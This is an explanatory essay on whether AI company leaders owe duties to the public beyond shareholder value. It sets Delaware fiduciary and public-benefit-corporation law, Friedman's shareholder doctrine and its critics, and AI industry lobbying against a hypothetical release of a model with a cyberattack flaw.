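# What AI company leaders owe the public beyond shareholder value, and the case for long-term over short-term choices

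## What company law requires of AI company leaders

The people who run AI companies decide what to build, how thoroughly to test it and when to sell it. These decisions affect shareholders, but they also affect people who own no shares, including customers, workers whose jobs change and members of the public who may never use the product. Company law has rules about whose interests a company's leaders must serve. It makes sense to start with those rules because a leader accused of putting profit first can reply that the law left no alternative.

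Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, and could release it on Monday. Its safety team has found that the model sometimes gives usable help to people planning cyberattacks, and wants three more months to fix that. A rival is about to launch a competing product, and the company will lose customers every month it waits.

That choice raises three questions: whether the law requires one of the two courses, whether it permits both, and which one is morally right. These can have different answers. For example, Milton Friedman argued that executives should make money for their shareholders within the law. This is a claim about what executives ought to do, and a person could accept or reject it without knowing what a judge would order.

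Shareholders (stockholders, in American usage) own the company. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and supervises the executives. Directors and executives owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest. Shareholder value is the worth of the company to its owners, which investors usually judge by its share price or expected future profits. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm to patients doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Short-termism means giving up greater long-run value for a smaller gain now.

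Externalities and short-termism are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for the law. Shareholders have every reason to object to a rushed release that ends up ruining the company, which is short-termism. But even patient shareholders may be content with one that makes the company rich while harming other people, which is an externality. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, is concerned with externalities when he writes about AI. His *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (2025) lists carbon-based energy, tobacco, leaded petrol, opioids and the industrial chemicals known as PFAS as products whose makers had strong incentives to take the profits and leave others with the harm.

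### The claim that directors must maximise profit

Many directors appear to believe that the law obliges them to maximise profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that companies shed their social commitments over time, partly because boards think they have a fiduciary duty to maximise shareholder value. The chapter calls this belief incorrect. The case law is more mixed than either view suggests, and it starts with a dispute over dividends at a car company.

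In the year to July 1916, the Ford Motor Company sold 472,350 cars and made a profit of almost $60 million. It held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of the shares, announced that the company would stop paying special dividends and pay only its regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, about 2 per cent of that profit. The rest would go into doubling the factory and building an iron smelter. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could already sell every car it made. The cut reduced potential revenue by at least $48 million a year, based on the number of cars the factory could produce. Ford said publicly that he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued.

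In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change it. The court upheld an order to pay a large special dividend but refused to stop the company's expansion. "The judges are not business experts," it wrote, and it accepted that companies must often plan for a long future. It also left wages, working hours and prices to the directors' good-faith discretion.

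Ford won on the strategy but lost on the dividend, largely because his own testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. He could have given business reasons for keeping the cash. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash for its new River Rouge plant. Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about stockholders' profit a gratuitous remark. The case also comes from Michigan, so no Delaware judge has to follow it.

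Delaware has a similar case that is harder to dismiss, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, the auction company eBay bought 28.4 per cent of craigslist, the classified-advertising website, in August 2004. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and ran the site largely as a free public service. After eBay began competing with craigslist, the two men took three steps against it in January 2008. They staggered the directors' terms, which made it harder for a minority owner to elect anyone. They issued new shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9 per cent. They also adopted a poison pill, which makes it prohibitively expensive for any one buyer to build up a large holding. They said the pill would preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

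In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the staggered terms and struck down the other two measures. He wrote that he admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but that they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, so their duties included promoting the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He could not accept a policy that openly sought not to maximise the company's economic value. He added that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, there would have been no one to object.

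The duty is owed to the other shareholders, and it has force when one of them complains. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and his reasoning does not make a free website unlawful.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Delaware Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) has since restated the general rule for ordinary companies. Directors must seek to maximise the corporation's long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end". The rule concerns the value of the specific firm the directors serve, so they have no duty to count the damage it does elsewhere, even to other companies that its shareholders own.

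The board of an ordinary Delaware corporation must treat its shareholders' interest as the goal, which means pursuing long-term value within the law. No rule obliges the board to take the largest profit available this quarter.

### How much room the business judgment rule leaves

The duty to serve shareholders rarely decides a case, because judges seldom check whether a decision served shareholders well. Delaware courts have three levels of review. Under the mildest and most common, the business judgment rule, judges presume that informed, disinterested directors acted properly. In situations such as takeover defences and sales of the company, judges apply enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors acted reasonably. The strictest test, entire fairness, applies when directors or controlling owners stand on both sides of a deal.

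Under the business judgment rule, a shareholder who accuses directors of carelessness must show gross negligence, which in company law is close to recklessness. A shareholder who accuses them of squandering money must show waste, which, as Cook explains, means the company received essentially nothing for what it gave. Even a shareholder who proves carelessness may collect nothing from the directors personally, because Delaware companies routinely adopt charter provisions that excuse directors from paying damages for it. Those provisions do not cover disloyalty, as The D&O Diary notes in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

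This rule readily allows spending on other people. Chandler's examples were charitable donations, higher wages and promoting a particular company culture. A court will not question a rational judgment that such things ultimately help stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they had adopted a poison pill, which courts review under the tougher standard of enhanced scrutiny, and because they made no serious attempt to connect their culture to profit.

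The board with the unreleased model has a much easier task. It could record in its minutes that an attack traced to the model would bring lawsuits, that business customers avoid suppliers they distrust, that a public failure would invite tighter regulation, or that the company's best researchers might resign. Any one of these reasons would tie the three-month delay to the company's interest, and a judge would not ask whether the forecast behind it was correct.

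The same presumption protects directors who read the safety team's memo, discuss it properly and conclude that the rival's launch matters more, because they too have made an informed business judgment. Company law leaves the choice to directors, so it cannot be relied on to produce caution. A chief executive who says that fiduciary duty forced the early release is describing a preference, or pressure from investors. That pressure can be real, and Strine argues that without strong legal boundaries, leaders' resolve to behave well erodes once stockholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous competitors.

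Directors' discretion has limits. A director with a personal interest in the outcome can lose the presumption of the business judgment rule. A board that announced it was sacrificing its shareholders for humanity's sake would repeat Ford's mistake. Directors also may not knowingly break the law, even when doing so is profitable. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), Rhee includes knowing violation of law among the forms of corporate bad faith. Outside regulation therefore affects directors' duties. If a statute required certain tests before release, skipping them to beat a rival would no longer count as a business judgment.

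### The duty to watch the central risks

Directors can also fail in their duties by paying no attention. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and they must not consciously ignore the warnings it produces. A breach counts as disloyalty, so the usual charter protection does not apply.

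The leading modern example is the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In early 2015 it had an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that contaminates food, and three people died. According to the law firm Foley, in *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the company had to recall all its products, close all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder used a legal right to inspect company records and found no sign that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety.

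In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a bad-faith claim against Blue Bell's directors to proceed. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* quotes the court's description of food safety as "essential and mission critical" to the company. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that nominal compliance with food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety. Jones Day did not think the decision marked a major change.

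Later cases support this. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes a judge who called *Caremark* "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and describes two lawsuits against Boeing's board. One, over the board's oversight of aircraft safety, survived a motion to dismiss and ended in 2021 in one of the largest settlements of its kind. The other followed the loss of a door plug from a Boeing aircraft above Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the court dismissed it on 13 August 2026. The shareholders had alleged dozens of red flags, but the court found that the board had set up robust reporting and had exercised its judgment about the reports it received. Trials are even rarer. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July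 2025, and Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that it was perhaps the first *Caremark* trial involving a public company's director.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that as of May 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on a *Caremark* claim about AI risk. The outcome of such a claim would depend largely on whether the judge considered model safety mission critical. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, finds no clear test for this in the cases, but suggests that the label fits best where a company has a single line of business and breaking the law could stop it from operating. A company that sells little besides frontier models seems similar to Blue Bell in having a single line of business. Whether breaking the law could stop it from operating depends on how much binding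 safety law exists.

*Caremark* requires the company to have a way for the safety team's finding to reach the board, and the board may not ignore it. Once the directors have considered the finding, they are free to release the model on Monday. Even a successful *Caremark* suit would do little for the public, since shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. People injured by a product have to rely on other law, such as product liability.

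### When the company is for sale

An ordinary board has the least freedom when it sells control of the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision, directors who have decided to sell control must get the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. Cook quotes an earlier article in which Strine writes that the board cannot consider which bidder would be the better steward for employees, customers, communities or society generally. Short of a legal obstacle, "dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered". The business judgment rule gives directors less room here for long-run arguments about reputation and trust, because shareholders who have sold for cash no longer have a stake in the company's future.

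### Delaware's public benefit corporation

Founders who want a different rule can form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation statute contain the rules for PBCs (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*). The 2026 amendments to the statute changed only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards Layton's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), so they did not change the PBC sections.

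Ordinary company law applies to a public benefit corporation (PBC) on any matter the special PBC sections don't cover. A PBC's certificate of incorporation must name one or more specific public benefits. The law defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effects can be, for example, artistic, charitable, economic, scientific or technological.

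The central provision, section 365(a), requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. An ordinary board doesn't have to pursue the last two for their own sake. A PBC's board could hold back the model because of the danger to hospitals and record that reason in the minutes, without having to present the decision as a way to protect the company's reputation.

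Section 365(b) then makes the balancing duty very easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The statute sets no weights or order of priority, so a board passes if it gives safety a great deal of weight, and most likely even if it gives it very little. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance. If there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith under the charter provisions that shield directors from damages, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

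The public has no claim, because under Section 365(b) directors owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. The company materially affected the patients whose hospital lost its computers, so its directors should have considered them, but the patients cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

Reporting is also mainly to shareholders. Section 366 requires a statement at least every two years that sets out the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment. The directors choose the standards and judge the company's progress against them. The company need not publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

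That leaves only large shareholders to enforce the balance. Under section 367, plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which is $20 billion of stock at a valuation of $1 trillion. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a stock market listing would allow many more investors to sue. They might do so because the company did too little for the public or because it did too much.

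The recent case of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, gives some idea of how this works in practice. Early in 2025 the company was about to fall short of the $17 million in cash that its loan agreements required. Two funds that had already lent it almost $109 million offered $20 million more, on terms that let them turn their loans into shares at a small fraction of the 2021 price. Their combined stake would rise from about 25 per cent to nearly 85. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Some of the shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better offer.

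Cook dismissed the suit on 29 July 2026. He held that *Revlon*'s duty to get the best price does not bind a PBC's board, because it is inconsistent with a statute that requires directors to balance three interests. He left open whether a court might still review how reasonably a PBC's directors had balanced those interests in a sale. The plaintiffs had complained only about the price and had not properly alleged that the committee ignored students or anyone else.

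*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) treats the decision as a landmark, and on the law it is one. But it is a slightly awkward example for anyone promoting the PBC, because the statute's balancing rule protected a committee that had handed control to two investment funds, and Cook did not have to find that the deal helped any student. The form gives directors freedom from shareholders and leaves them to decide how to use it.

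### A very high offer from the wrong buyer

The difference between the two kinds of company shows most clearly in a takeover. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, cited Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example of how profit and public good can conflict. Twitter was an ordinary Delaware company. Its board first adopted a poison pill, then agreed to sell for about $44 billion in cash, and sued Musk to complete the purchase when he tried to withdraw. The directors of such a company might believe that the buyer will be bad for the public.

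Under the ordinary rules, directors may refuse to sell the company. No general duty obliges them to accept an offer merely because it exceeds today's share price, and Chandler noted that they may use a poison pill against a bid that undervalues the company or to force a bidder to negotiate. But their reason for refusing must be about value. If the offer is so high that they cannot honestly claim the company will ever be worth as much on its own, they are left with the argument that the buyer would harm the public, which is of the kind that failed in *eBay*. If they decide to sell for cash, *Revlon* applies, and they cannot choose a lower offer because that buyer would do less harm to the public.

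If directors reject a profitable but harmful policy, shareholders are unlikely to protect them from a buyer who would adopt it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes Hart and Zingales's explanation. In a company with many owners, one person's shares almost never decide whether a takeover succeeds, so even an owner who dislikes what the buyer will do feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who foresee this may adopt the policy themselves to keep their jobs.

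If the company is a PBC, its directors may weigh the harm openly. They could turn down the high bid or sell for less to a buyer they trust, and *Drakes Landing* suggests that a court would protect either decision if the directors were informed and disinterested. It is less clear whether they could keep a poison pill in place indefinitely for the public's sake, because Cook was reviewing a deal that directors had approved, not one they had blocked. They could also take the $44 billion. Nobody outside the company could sue to stop them, and a shareholder who sued would face the same lenient test.

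Public benefit corporation (PBC) status also doesn't by itself change who elects the board. Shareholders who want the money can elect directors who will accept it, unless someone else has the power to appoint directors. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and Anthropic's trust both have that power, in different forms.

Ordinary companies' boards may be gaining legal protection that narrows the gap between the two forms. In 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporate statute, which shields certain transactions from challenge when disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Greco and Guarnera think the section may now also protect ordinary companies' sales of control. If they are right, an ordinary board would still have a duty to seek the best price, but shareholders would find that duty harder to enforce.

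### The British contrast

Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. The director must also have regard to, among other things, the long-term consequences of a decision, the interests of employees, and the company's effect on the community and the environment. British lawyers call this approach enlightened shareholder value. A British board must consider these matters, which an ordinary Delaware board is allowed but not required to do, but only as part of pursuing the shareholders' benefit and not as ends that could outweigh it.

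*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the duty of directors across common-law countries and concludes that employees have an exceptionally limited ability to enforce it when a board replaces them with AI.

The Associated Press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are ordinary business corporations.

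## The case for serving shareholders and leaving the public interest to law

Company law gives the leaders of AI companies wide discretion but little guidance on how to use it. One long-standing view is that they should make money for their shareholders and leave voters and legislatures to look after everyone else. The economist Milton Friedman, its best-known advocate, saw this view as a defence of democracy, because he did not want unelected executives to decide what was good for the public. Critics often treat it as a defence of greed.

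### Friedman's argument

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, starts from the fact that an executive is an employee. A company's owners hire someone to run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the basic rules of society. Executives may act on a social conscience with their own money and time, by giving away their salaries, refusing to work for a company they disapprove of, or resigning.

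He then argues that an executive's "social responsibility" adds nothing to this unless it means acting against the owners' interest, for example by cutting pollution further than the law requires and further than the company's own interest justifies. The money for that comes from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Any of them could have given it to the same cause if they had wanted to.

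In effect, Friedman argues, the executive has collected a tax and decided how to spend it. Democracies limit that power through elections, legislatures and courts, but none of these controls the executive. Shareholders get to choose executives only because executives are supposed to work for shareholders. If executives act as civil servants, the public should choose them through a political process. He also doubts that they would do the job well, since skill at running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation or poverty.

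Suppose the company that could release its flawed model on Monday would lose $100 million in profit by spending three months fixing it first. On this account, a chief executive who delays purely for the public's sake has taxed the shareholders $100 million and spent it on other people's cybersecurity. If the executive delays because a scandal would cost the company even more, that is good management. Friedman does not object to spending that serves a company's long-run interest, but he thinks it is hypocritical to call it social responsibility.

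Friedman's doctrine has limits that could matter a good deal for AI. Executives must obey the law and what he calls "ethical custom", and his closing formula rules out deception and fraud. A company that told customers its model had passed a safety test it had failed would break his rule, even if the lie were profitable. Ethical custom is harder to pin down, and Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that Friedman never elaborates on it. If ordinary morality forbids knowingly giving criminals a dangerous tool, his executive may not be free to release the model on Monday either. But the closing formula omits ethical custom and requires only open and free competition without deception or fraud, which is a much weaker restraint.

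Friedman also accepts that owners may want something other than money. People can set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and its manager has a duty to provide those services. By the same reasoning, investors who knowingly buy shares in a public benefit corporation have agreed to let directors weigh other interests, so directors who do so are hardly taxing those investors without consent. His argument applies more strongly to executives of ordinary companies such as Meta and Alphabet, whose shareholders have made no such agreement.

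### Why one goal might be better than several

In a 2001 essay on stakeholder theory, the economist Michael Jensen supported Friedman's case by arguing that executives can't balance several interests in a way that outsiders can check. Suppose a board tells a manager to maximise both profit and market share. The manager can increase both for a while, but eventually a price cut will raise market share but lower profit, and the board hasn't said how much profit each extra point of market share is worth. Without that figure, the manager has no reasoned way to choose and is accountable to nobody, because nobody can show afterwards that the choice was wrong.

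Jensen's solution was for managers to judge every trade-off by its effect on the company's long-run value. Under this rule, they should spend another dollar on employees, customers or neighbours as long as it adds at least a dollar to that value.

An AI company's chief executive whose stated aim is to benefit humanity can justify releasing a model early because doctors and programmers get a better tool three months sooner, or delaying it because the delay protects hospitals from attack. A critic would struggle to prove that either decision betrayed the aim.

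Jensen thought that maximising value serves society only when companies bear the costs they impose on others and face real competition. He left externalities and monopoly to governments, so his argument depends on competent government as much as Friedman's does.

The law professors Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, found a similar vagueness in American law. In 2019, 32 states had statutes that let directors consider interests other than those of shareholders. Of these, 31 mentioned employees, 13 mentioned society and only two mentioned the environment, while 14 had a catch-all phrase for anyone or anything else. Advocates of stakeholder governance mostly leave directors to decide whose interests count and how much. Colin Mayer, one such advocate, replied that leaders often have to make hard choices without clear answers. Bebchuk and Tallarita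 did not dispute this, but argued that if leaders have this discretion, stakeholders will get only what leaders have some incentive to give them.

### What became of a famous promise

A well-publicised pledge gave them a chance to test this. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of major American companies, announced that it was moving away from shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders. The 181 chief executives who first signed its statement committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

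Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita asked who had approved the decision to sign at 173 of the companies whose chief executives signed the statement. Of the 48 companies that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it without board approval, and one said the board had approved it. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives did not expect the statement to change much.

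Most of the companies never answered, so the 48 that did may not be typical, although it is hard to see why companies that had consulted their boards would be more reluctant to say so. The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, more or less confirmed the conclusion when he told the *Financial Times* that most of the signatories believed they were already trying to run their companies this way, and asked why they would need board approval for that.

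Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, collected more than 600 documents from 128 American public companies that had signed the pledge. Two years after the pledge, most of the companies still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first. Shareholders had submitted more than 40 proposals about carrying out the statement, and no company accepted that it had to change anything as a result. The companies also still paid directors in ways that tied their interests to shareholder value, and used no measure of how well directors had served anyone else.

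Governance documents don't show how a company treats its workers or neighbours, and some signatories may have treated both well all along. But the two studies are good evidence that a voluntary promise changes little while the same people appoint and pay the directors. Friedman would have expected this, but his remedy isn't the only one. A founder who distrusts promises could also change who appoints the directors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

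### When the law is late

Friedman leaves the public interest to elected governments, which can be slow. According to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the nonprofit American Action Forum had counted at least 99 AI bills in the current US Congress by October 2026, about half of which aimed to reduce harms from the technology. But a bill doesn't restrain companies until it becomes law, and a company's safety team may find a dangerous flaw long before legislators hear of it.

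Friedman addressed the argument that some problems are too urgent to leave to politics. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way by undemocratic means. He acknowledged that a free society makes it hard for good people to do good, but he thought this a small drawback compared with the benefit of making it hard for evil people to do evil.

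This is a strong reply when the public has debated a proposal and rejected it, but much weaker when the company has only just discovered the danger and nobody has had a chance to persuade anyone. Hart and Zingales add that some kinds of good conduct, such as treating workers with dignity, are difficult to write into a regulation. A rule against releasing models that give attackers too much help would be similarly difficult to write.

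Friedman's defenders can also reply that the law of fraud, negligence and product liability already exists, and that courts can apply it to a new model. An executive who learns of a danger can report it to the government, which usually costs shareholders far less than a three-month delay. Voters can also act quickly when they see a problem and have a direct say. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. But a data centre is easier to see than a flaw in an unreleased model, and none of these replies settles what the chief executive should do if the government does not respond in time.

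### Companies that lobby over their own rules

In Friedman's division of labour, governments write the rules and companies compete within them. But companies also try to influence the rules, and his doctrine seems to require it. If $1 million of lobbying would defeat a safety law that would cost the company $100 million, an executive who declines to spend it has let the shareholders down. Friedman could hardly ask executives to hold back for democracy's sake. He concedes the same point about companies that present self-interest as social responsibility. He thinks the practice harms a free society, but says he cannot consistently ask them to stop, because that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility.

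OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026. The Project On Government Oversight calculates that this was 61 per cent more than in the same quarter of 2025. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

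Much more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms. The money went to groups that do not disclose their donors and to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. The sum is small for the industry. Campaign Legal Center reports valuations of close to $1 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic, and $180 million is about 0.02% of $1 trillion.

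The donors disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

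The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. In the June 2026 Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one of those races, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million in combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs and found that most of the money in competitive races had backed losers.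 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A defender of Friedman could find some support in this, since voters were able to resist the money and rival companies paid for opposing campaigns. It is also not obvious that giving executives wider responsibilities would help. Anthropic's leaders say they want stronger safeguards for the public's benefit, but they too are unelected and have used company money to influence the law.

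Election results are a poor measure of influence, however. White attributes much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. A count of wins and losses won't include a legislator who drops a bill to avoid an $8 million campaign against her. Congress also has limited power to stop the spending, because the Supreme Court has ruled that corporations have a constitutional right to support political campaigns.

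This objection seriously undermines Friedman's position because he relies on law to protect the public, yet his doctrine gives companies a reason to weaken that law whenever doing so is profitable. He could say that ethical custom requires restraint in lobbying, but then he would be asking executives to give up profit for the public's sake.

### Harms that no court can repair

Laws that make companies pay for damage also give them a reason to prevent it. That incentive fails when the damage is larger than anything the company could pay. If releasing a model carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But if the company has only $100 billion, it would go bankrupt after paying that much, and its shareholders would not owe the rest. Its own expected bill is therefore $1 billion. Spending $3 billion to remove the risk would be worthwhile for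 society, but shareholders would lose money on it. Payment also cannot compensate people who are killed.

Friedman's defenders can answer that law can act before damage occurs. Governments make drug companies test medicines before selling them, and they could require tests, licences or insurance for frontier models. Friedman's argument is compatible with strict laws of this kind. A general rule also has an advantage over one executive's judgment, because estimates of a 1 per cent risk are unreliable and a less cautious rival may put the same risk at nearly zero.

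It's a good reply as long as the law is in place in time. A late law still lets victims recover some of their losses if the harm is repairable, but it does nothing for them if the harm is irreparable, and the company's leaders may be the only people who could have prevented it. Friedman's executive could still refuse to run that risk on the grounds of ethical custom, since few people think a business may gamble with strangers' lives for profit, but would then no longer be leaving the public interest to law.

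### What shareholders want besides money

Hart and Zingales accept that executives of many public companies should serve the shareholders, but they disagree with Friedman about what shareholders want. The people who ultimately own shares also buy electric cars because they worry about pollution, and pay extra for free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution wouldn't want a company they partly own to do the same. They conclude that companies should maximise shareholders' welfare, which includes their ethical concerns, rather than the market value of the shares.

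Friedman would tell the company to earn the money and let shareholders spend it on the causes they choose. That works if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, but often they can't. Suppose the company with the flawed model has a million shares. Delaying the release would cost $100 million, or $100 per share. If the company releases the model on Monday, attackers will do damage that would cost $120 million to repair, or $120 per share.

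| | Extra profit per share | Cost per share of repairing the damage | Result for an owner who wants no lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait three months | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release on Monday | $100 | $120 | −$20 |

An early release raises the value of the shares but leaves this owner $20 per share worse off. If the damage is irreparable, no dividend is large enough to fix it. Charity is different because $100 from the company does roughly as much good as $100 from a shareholder, so Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that companies should leave charitable giving to individuals.

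Most owners don't care about strangers' losses as much as their own. In Hart and Zingales's model, each shareholder gives the damage a weight between 0 and 1, and votes to avoid it if

weight × damage > profit given up.

With damage of $120 per share and $100 of profit at stake, the weight must be above 100/120, or about 0.83, so only a very public-spirited shareholder would vote to wait. If the damage were $1,000 per share, any weight above 0.1 would be enough. The proposal therefore makes the most difference where a company can do enormous harm for a modest profit.

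Letting shareholders vote on company policy also partly answers Jensen. Directors would still have a single goal, and the votes would determine how much profit to give up to reduce harm. Shareholders who cared only about money would vote against any costly restraint. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* adds that a vote eases Friedman's worry about self-interested managers, because managers would no longer choose the social objectives on their own.

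Friedman would not have been satisfied with a shareholder vote. He criticised activist shareholders at General Motors for trying to make other shareholders contribute to causes against their will, and a 60–40 vote does the same to the losing 40 per cent. Still, a shareholder who loses a vote can sell their shares, which is much easier than leaving a country to avoid its taxes.

Shareholder votes also have practical limits. A board could hardly publish the details of a security flaw and hold a vote before Monday, so shareholders would have to approve a general policy in advance. Where a founder controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, the result would mainly reflect the founder's conscience. The interests of a patient in a hospital that loses its computers would count only as much as shareholders cared about them.

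### Owners of the whole market

Some investors have a financial reason to care about the harm a company does to others. Large pension funds and index funds own a small part of almost every listed company, so when one company damages another, they own part of both. Suppose an AI developer would gain $100 million by releasing a product early, but the release would do $120 million of damage to other listed companies. A fund that holds 5 per cent of every listed company, including the developer, would gain $5 million through its stake in the developer and lose $6 million through the rest of its portfolio. Even managers who cared only about the fund's returns would want the developer to wait.

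The developer's directors have no legal duty to act on that preference, so the fund would have to use its votes or persuade them.

The public might not benefit if directors did listen to their shareholders. Hart and Zingales note that managers who maximised the combined value of the companies their shareholders own would avoid some of the damage that companies do to each other, but might also exploit their joint monopoly power without making an agreement that could be challenged under antitrust law. A fund with stakes in several AI developers would gain if they stopped rushing out unsafe models, but also if they stopped competing on price.

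AI can also harm many people without directly reducing the fund's returns. If the attack hits a public hospital, the fund loses nothing directly. If AI lets listed companies replace their staff and keep the savings, the fund profits from the wages those workers lose.

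## The case for direct duties to the public

A patient in a hospital that attackers might shut down could reasonably want firmer protection than shareholders' consciences or portfolios provide. Four arguments for such protection conclude that the leaders of AI companies owe something to the public directly, even when it costs shareholders money. The arguments rest on different facts: these companies expose people to danger, hold great power, have made promises, and sell in markets that often fail. Someone can therefore reject one argument and accept the others. The duties are moral, so a company could breach them without breaking any law.

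### Danger without consent

Most people already accept the argument from risk when it comes to drivers and builders.

1. Anyone who exposes other people to serious danger without their consent owes them reasonable care and a justification they could accept.
2. AI companies sometimes expose people to serious danger without their consent.
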